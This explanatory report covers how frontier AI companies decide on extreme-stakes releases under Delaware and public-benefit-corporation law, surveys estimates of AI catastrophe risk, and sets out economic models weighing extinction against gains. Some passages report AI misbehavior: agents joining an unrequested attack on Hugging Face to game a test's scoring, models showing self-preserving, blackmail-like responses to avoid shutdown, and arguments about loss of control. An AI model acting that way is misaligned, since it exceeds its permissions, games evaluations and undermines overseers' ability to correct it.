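# How frontier AI companies govern decisions with extreme stakes

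## Who decides at a frontier AI company, and under what law

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known. Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI business, now part of his rocket company SpaceX) compete with them. Most of these companies' decisions are ordinary business, but a few are extreme-stakes decisions, meaning that some informed people think the possible outcomes include human extinction or very large gains in welfare. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. It gave investors similar warnings before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

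General corporate law determines who makes decisions with extreme stakes inside a frontier AI company, whom they answer to, and who can sue them. Judges and legislators developed that law for much smaller dangers.

### A release with mixed test results

In a hypothetical case, a company has finished training a model that writes software better than anything on sale. In safety tests, the model refused nearly every request for help with a biological weapon. In a few other tests, it took actions its users had not asked for, and the testers cannot tell whether it would do so more often in real use. A rival will launch a comparable product in two weeks.

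The researchers see the test results first. They work under the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. They do not usually make the decision, but they have a good deal of influence over it because they choose the tests and write the summary. "We found no evidence of serious misbehavior" and "we could not rule out serious misbehavior" may both accurately describe the same data.

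The chief executive and a few senior colleagues then decide whether to release the model, hold it back or offer it with restrictions. They also know how many customers and how much revenue the company would lose by delaying.

The board of directors sits above them, and company law puts it in charge of the corporation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and oversees the rest. It meets periodically and leaves most product decisions to management, so whether it considers this model depends on the company's rules and on what executives choose to bring to it. Some AI companies have added a committee for such decisions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard reported in October 2026 that its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At OpenAI,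 a committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can halt a release.

Owners have the least direct control over releases, since they do not vote on them and can only choose directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that even the independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's board cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust can only replace directors, who could then replace him, and that process is slow when a rival is launching in two weeks.

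Details of board procedure can settle a close case. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board on 7 October, before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive broke ties, so if the board had split evenly over a release, the chief executive would have cast the deciding vote in a review of their own judgment.

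### Other decisions with extreme stakes

The decision to release a model attracts the most attention because the public can see it, but a company makes several comparable decisions before and after release. The earliest is whether to start a large training run, which ties up computing capacity and money for months and produces a model whose abilities nobody knows exactly in advance. If some of those abilities are dangerous, the model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it or it could act outside its instructions.

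A company can use a new model for its own research long before customers get access to it, and it need not announce that it is doing so. Anthropic treats this internal use as a risk in its own right in its prospectus. Its models already contribute to its research and development, and the company warns that this could produce new models it is unable to test properly or make safe, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

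Pausing a training run or keeping a finished model off the market is also a decision. It delays whatever good the model would have done, and it may let a less careful company take the lead.

Decisions about raising and committing capital may constrain all the others, though they look the least like safety decisions. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and later agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceX contracts alone come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month.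 At full capacity, the SpaceX contracts would take more than half of that monthly revenue.

The company could still pause under such contracts. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to absorb a delay of some months. But most of its cloud agreements are noncancelable, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by thezvi. The directors who approve the financing therefore make a later pause more expensive, because a board that wants to hold back a model in 2028 will still have to pay for chips its predecessors ordered in 2026.

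### What directors owe the company

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the corporation and those it is run for. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit rather than their own.

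Courts enforce the duty of care lightly because of the business judgment rule, a presumption under which they leave informed, good-faith board decisions alone even when those decisions turn out badly. Suppose the directors in the example read the test report, question the safety team for an afternoon and approve the release, and the model later does great damage. A judge will ask how they decided and whether any of them had a conflicting interest, but not whether a wiser board would have waited. The judge will apply the same test if the directors refuse the release and the rival takes the market. The rule protects even reckless decisions, unless the recklessness amounts to bad faith.

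*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes a norm of shareholder wealth maximization for ordinary corporations, strongest in Delaware, under which financial returns should prevail when safety and profit conflict. According to the paper, the business judgment rule still gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. A board can nearly always argue that a disaster would ruin the company too, and a court will nearly always accept that argument.

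This works well as a legal defense, but it is a poor guide to what directors should do about extinction, because stockholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion and a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying everything, the expected financial loss to stockholders is $1.5 billion. If the release would add $5 billion to the company's value, a calculation confined to stockholder wealth favors going ahead, however large the loss to everyone else. Directors who refuse are relying more on the court's deference than on the logic of maximizing value.

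The deference also has a limit when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it so far exceeded their advisers' valuation. By the same reasoning, the board of an ordinary AI company may decline to release a dangerous model but might still be obliged to sell the company, including the model, to a buyer who will release it.

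### The duty to watch critical risks

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but it gives less protection to directors who never considered a risk. Since *Caremark* (1996), Delaware courts have held that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to it, and must then monitor its reports. Directors who don't make that effort breach their duty of loyalty and can be held personally liable.

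The leading modern example is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a stockholder's suit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. The company had to recall all its products in 2015 after listeria spread through its plants and three people died. The complaint alleged that management had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014 alone, while the minutes of the board's meetings recorded no discussion of them. The board met on 19 February 2015, when the contamination was already in the company's products, and again did not discuss it. The first recall began four days later. Chief Justice Strine (2019), writing for Delaware's Supreme Court, held that the suit could go ahead. He called food safety "intrinsically critical" to a company that sold one kind of food, yet on the facts alleged the board had no committee for it, set aside no regular time to discuss it and did not require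 management to report on it.

The directors argued that government inspectors visited the plants and that the company had safety manuals and outside audits. The court found this irrelevant because the duty concerns the board, and inspections and manuals show only what management was doing. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that publishes long safety reports on its models but has no arrangement for its directors to hear the results.

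In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let stockholders proceed with claims against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX airliner, two of which had crashed. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of recent cases about product safety. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had focused on rapid production at the expense of airworthiness. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

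The rulings in these two cases held only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the suits to continue, not that the directors had done wrong. Most such suits fail. Strine repeats the courts' usual description of the claim as possibly the hardest in corporation law for a plaintiff to win, and lists suits that were dismissed after General Motors customers died and Citigroup lost billions of dollars. Those boards had some system of oversight, and even a poor system is usually enough, because courts consider whether directors tried, not how well the system worked.

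The claim belongs to the corporation, so a stockholder who sues on its behalf, in a derivative suit, must also normally show that a majority of the board could not judge impartially whether to bring the case. In *Marchand*, the plaintiff needed to show this for eight directors, and the lower court counted only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led the fundraising for a college building that bore his name. Close ties like these may be common on the boards of young companies still led by their founders.

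Under the oversight duty, the directors in the example need a channel through which test results reach them, and they must not knowingly ignore a warning. Once they have heard that the results are mixed, they may still approve the release. Damages in a derivative suit go to the corporation for its own losses, and the Blue Bell suit concerned what stockholders lost in the company's cash crisis, not the three deaths. Such a suit can discourage negligence that would hurt the company, but it cannot do much about a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

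### Ordinary corporation, nonprofit, public benefit corporation

Two leading AI companies chose not to rely on the ordinary corporate form because both worried that a company bound to pursue profit would take too many risks.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors pursue a stated mission, may not distribute profits, and can put safety first without explaining how stockholders would gain. But there are also no stockholders to vote the directors out or sue them, so enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf and has many other duties. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a severe accountability problem in boards that choose their own successors, and they think a pure nonprofit could not raise the capital that frontier AI needs. They also report contrary evidence on accountability from Denmark and elsewhere in Europe, where foundations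 with self-perpetuating boards own ordinary businesses. Most studies find that these businesses perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. Insulation from lawsuits does not seem to have ruined them, although none had stakes like those of frontier AI.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders, but its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A PBC board can hold back the model in the example and say openly that it did so for the public's sake. It could also weigh the public's interest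 when a buyer for the company appears, a point at which an ordinary corporation's board no longer has that leeway.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance competing interests, but the duty is easy to satisfy and weakly enforced. A decision meets the test if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Holding company stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director with a fortune in shares can still qualify as disinterested when voting on a lucrative release. Unless the charter says otherwise, an unconflicted director's failure to balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on damages and indemnity. Delaware allows companies to shield directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and this provision extends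 the shield to bad balancing.

Under the same section, the public benefit does not create a duty from directors to members of the public. A person harmed by the released model may have other claims against the company, but cannot sue its directors for giving humanity too little weight. Only stockholders can bring that suit, and section 367 requires that together they own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

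Going public therefore changes who can sue. The Standard gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a plaintiff group needs about $30 billion of stock while the company is private, but only $2 million once it is listed. At the $70 to $78 a share in Anthropic's filing, that is about 25,600 to 28,600 shares, which a moderately funded advocacy group could buy. The group would still have to meet the usual conditions for derivative suits, including having owned stock at the time of the decision it challenges, and would still face the lenient test. Investors who think the board is giving up too much money for safety can sue under the same section, and there are likely to be more of them.

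A PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, measured against objectives and standards that its own board has chosen. The statute does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the company may bind itself to do either.

### What the law leaves to the directors

Delaware law allows directors to be very cautious but requires little caution of them. In all three forms, directors can usually forgo profit to avoid a catastrophe. A PBC may even warn its investors that it will do so. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term stockholder value, NDTV Profit reports. It also states, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its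 goal is to help humanity* (2026).

McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that the benefit form alone does little, because nothing in it stops a company from using the public as a pretext while pursuing profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* is milder but also calls the form insufficient. It says PBC status gives the board legal latitude to weigh outside harms when deciding, for instance, whether to deploy a system, but does not make directors accountable to the people who would bear those harms. Earlier publicly traded PBCs offer little guidance because they were far smaller than Anthropic when it listed; they included the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

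If the law mostly leaves the choice to directors, who picks the directors matters a great deal. In the five companies below, one person or a small group has most of the power to pick them. Anthropic is a controlled company under stock exchange rules, which means one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. That status exempts it from some board independence requirements, and it has used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, as The Standard reports. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so the Delaware cases do not bind its directors.

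| Company | Legal form, late 2026 | Who elects the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group PBC) under a nonprofit | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of those votes held by the co-founders' company |
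| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's stockholders; its two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation listed since June 2026 | SpaceX's stockholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes |

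## How large the stakes are thought to be

Directors with this much legal freedom still need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. The estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions about different periods.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

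AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

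The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," in the English wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a 25th percentile of 1% and a 75th of 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The answers vary widely, but most of these researchers put the chance at 1% or more, which is high for an event of this kind.

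The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, while the mean rose only slightly from 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can double the median. The question also counts permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, so 10% is not an estimate of extinction alone. The exact phrasing of this question seems to matter little, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four variants produced similar medians in 2023. Phrasing made a large difference elsewhere in the same survey, where researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave a date of 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

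Selection bias is another problem. Nine in ten of those invited did not answer. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to.

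The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The forecasts that don't assume a scenario come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

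| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

These figures are mostly lower than those from AI Impacts, even though a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction. Part of the gap may be because these questions have deadlines and leave out disempowerment. The median expert on the panel gives a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

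A survey can sound more alarming if it sets a lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. In a study by researchers at MIT, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that catastrophic harm in this study could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to privacy.

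Researchers who think extinction is possible may still worry more about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since the question asked only about their greatest worry.

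These estimates are about AI as a whole. A board deciding on one model needs to know how much that model adds to the danger, which these surveys did not cover.

### Statements by people who build the systems

People who run or helped build the leading companies often give higher figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance at 25% in September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this as his estimate of human extinction within the next few decades and contrasts it with its own panel's estimate of 2% by 2050. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate." He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading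 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Other leaders have been less specific. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk wrote in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity," the point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human understanding. That June, Altman said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes both remarks, which are about speed and don't address how likely a disaster is. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for strict regulation in 2026, Hindustan Times reports.

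Some employees are blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. In a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, a figure he called absurdly high.

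These people know the systems well, but they are not a representative sample of those who do. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented. Some also suspect that such warnings serve to advertise how powerful the product is. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, while Mary Phuong of DeepMind told the interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

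### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

A company faces few consequences for exaggerating or playing down a danger in an interview, but American securities law makes it liable to investors for material misstatements and omissions in a prospectus. The same law encourages long lists of warnings, since investors find it hard to sue over a risk the company disclosed.

Anthropic warns in its October 2026 prospectus that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The warning covers misuse, replication, weaponisation and a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic also says that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control," and that models can show "self-preserving" qualities and produce responses resembling blackmail to avoid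 being shut down. The harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure, Mint reports.

According to thezvi, the filing plays the danger down. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats getting models to behave as intended as a fairly ordinary problem, which he thinks is because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. The warning appears in about 94 pages of risk factors, alongside AI-specific taxes and copyright disputes. Those pages omit the chief executive's own earlier estimate of the danger, which was one in four. Still, the filing shows that Anthropic and its lawyers considered the danger material enough to disclose to people buying its shares, and it would be hard for the directors to claim later that nobody had raised it.

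### The expected gains

The same prospectus says AI could help cure major diseases such as cancer. It also suggests a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the work the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. That figure measures work people already do, so it is a poor guide to how much richer AI would make the world. If AI did the same work for the same price, the money would go to different people, but total output would not grow.

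In June and July 2026, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes economists forecast the gains from AI. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy, now 79 years, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one.

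The median expert expects advanced economies, which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. If that pace lasted, output would double about every 14 years instead of every 35. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. The forecast for developing economies is close to 6%, about what they averaged in the 2000s. It is no higher partly because some panelists think robots and AI would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

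Many panelists doubted that new treatments would account for most of the progress against disease in the near term. They blamed deaths from disease on poverty and weak health systems, and a better drug does little for a patient without access to a clinic. They also expected life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances.

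These gains depend on much the same progress as the dangers. The rapid scenario that adds ten years to American life expectancy by 2100 also raises the experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by then from 2% to 10%. A company that counts on the cures therefore cannot dismiss the risk by arguing that AI will never be that powerful.

### How capable the systems will become

An estimate of the danger from AI that escapes human control depends on how capable the systems will become, how likely capable systems are to escape control, and whether people will have time to correct the mistake. Suppose someone puts the chance of sufficiently capable systems this century at 80%, the chance that they escape control at 25%, and the chance that people then fail to correct it at 50%. The product is 10%. Someone else could share this view of the technology, and so accept the first two figures, but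 put the third at 5% and arrive at 1%, a tenth of the first estimate.

Many sceptics mainly dispute claims about AI's capabilities. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long held that models trained mostly on text lack the grasp of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also stresses the limits of current systems. He does not think there is "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections, according to thezvi, who offers to bet against him.

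The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes the sceptical case in light of the most impressive recent results. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and it released hundreds of further manuscripts on 6 October. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. His example is the equation of fifth degree. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves it. Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of the solutions, an idea that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has shown that it can do work like Abel's, but that nobody has explained how a system trained to meet objectives that people set would come up with a new framework like Galois's.

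He similarly argues that improving AI's components under human direction is very different from self-improvement that keeps itself going. AI already improves parts of the system that produces it, such as the code of its own software agents or the algorithms that train it. He compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many components but cannot get them to sustain one another as a living cell.

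This is a good argument against treating the recent proofs as evidence that runaway improvement has begun. It is less reassuring about danger, because designing a virus or breaking into a computer network may not require a new conceptual framework. Some mathematicians also disagree with him. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at producing conjectures and definitions.

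Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven prize problems by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, this happened 14 years before that date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median date for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was still 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. Low forecasts of catastrophe rest partly on slow timelines like this one, so they should rise if the timelines prove too slow. In the panel's own forecasts, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

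*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were also divided over whether AI that builds better AI would lead to explosive progress. Anthropic has taken a side commercially. By thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus, its core business plan is to have its models improve their successors.

### Whether people will keep control, and for how long they can correct mistakes

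Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their case depends on claims about control as well as capability, because a very capable system might still do what people want. They argue that the goals a system acquires in training will not last once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a system they have grown rather than designed.

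An incident in July 2026 lent some support to the worry about control. SMARTmania reports that during a security test, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and trick the scoring. Nobody had asked them to, and the researchers running the test did not know. The agents used means nobody had approved to pursue a goal people had given them, which is how many researchers expect a loss of control to start. But OpenAI found out about the attack and disclosed it, so the incident is not an example of a system that people cannot stop.

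Many researchers worry more about how people will use AI than about AI's own goals. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Some of the more optimistic forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also thought that deaths on a catastrophic scale would most plausibly involve human decisions, with AI playing a secondary role.

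For a board, the most important disagreement may be over whether there will be time to correct mistakes, because a permanent mistake is far more serious than one people can fix. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects spread over decades as organisations adapt. If they are right, people will see failures while they are still small and can respond with rules and better engineering. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, instead sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

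The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on its panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a very large one. A director who expects smaller disasters to serve as warnings can more easily justify releasing a model and watching it closely, while one who thinks the first serious failure could be permanent has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough.

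## Weighing a chance of extinction against large gains

A director who thinks a release could cause extinction or do enormous good needs a way to compare the two. The usual starting point is expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of doubling everyone's income and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Counted in income alone, its expected value is 1.9 times what people have now. But few people would take that bet with their own lives, because counting only income makes death no worse than losing one's income.

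Economists therefore work with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the people it affects. A utility function can give life a value and can reflect that an extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

### How long to run the AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this method to AI. In his first model, society chooses the number of years, T, for which it runs an advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, so it rises from c₀ to c = c₀ × exp(gT). Each year also carries a chance δ of extinction, which leaves a survival chance of exp(−δT). Society wants the largest possible value of

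exp(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and being dead counts as zero.

One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g and puts all future utility at risk with probability δ. The gain and the loss are equal when g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Rearranged, this is

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they get more out of each year of life and less out of each extra dollar. Society should stop when the multiple reaches g/δ.

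Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%, so the stopping point is 10. How rich people are by then depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), the multiple rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. To get from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, which takes 40 years. By comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three.

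With a curvature of 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a gain in consumption of only 57%. That gain takes about 4.5 years and carries about a 4% chance of extinction.

The answer changes this much because the two utility functions place different values on further gains to people who are already rich. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, however many doublings came before. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today, so utility today is 6. The first doubling adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and even infinite consumption would only bring the total to 7. Someone who already has 6 out of a possible 7 should not accept much risk of extinction to gain the rest.

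### Longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to the decision a board would face. It calculates the largest risk worth taking if adopting the AI carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. In the model, consumption without AI grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The table shows the highest acceptable risk under four assumptions about what a successful AI would bring.

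| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, halving mortality is worth far more than infinite wealth. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra dollars do. Jones also points out that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so the two trade off directly.

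But Jones assumes that AI doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect rapid progress to add about ten years to life expectancy by 2100. With ten extra years, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 9% at a curvature of 2. The median AI researcher's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is slightly above 9% and well below 29%, so the case for going ahead may depend on how much one expects AI to extend life.

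Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a similar one-off gamble. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, they find that the highest acceptable risk is 45% under logarithmic utility, 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5 and about 0.001% at a curvature of 2. The last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, although the curvature is the same and the promised growth is three times as fast.

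The difference comes from how the two papers value life. Jones chose his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much, so Jones's figures are the better guide here. Both papers extrapolate from everyday choices about money and risk to a choice about extinction, which Growiec and Prettner call uncharted territory. But they report that most estimates from individual behavior put the curvature above 1, which favors the more cautious rows of the table.

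### Paying to make the AI safer

A company can also spend money to lower the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI and asks how much society should spend on safety. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000).

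In his baseline case, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, or about $13,400 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive now. Also counting one future generation of the same size raises the best share to 29.5% of output.

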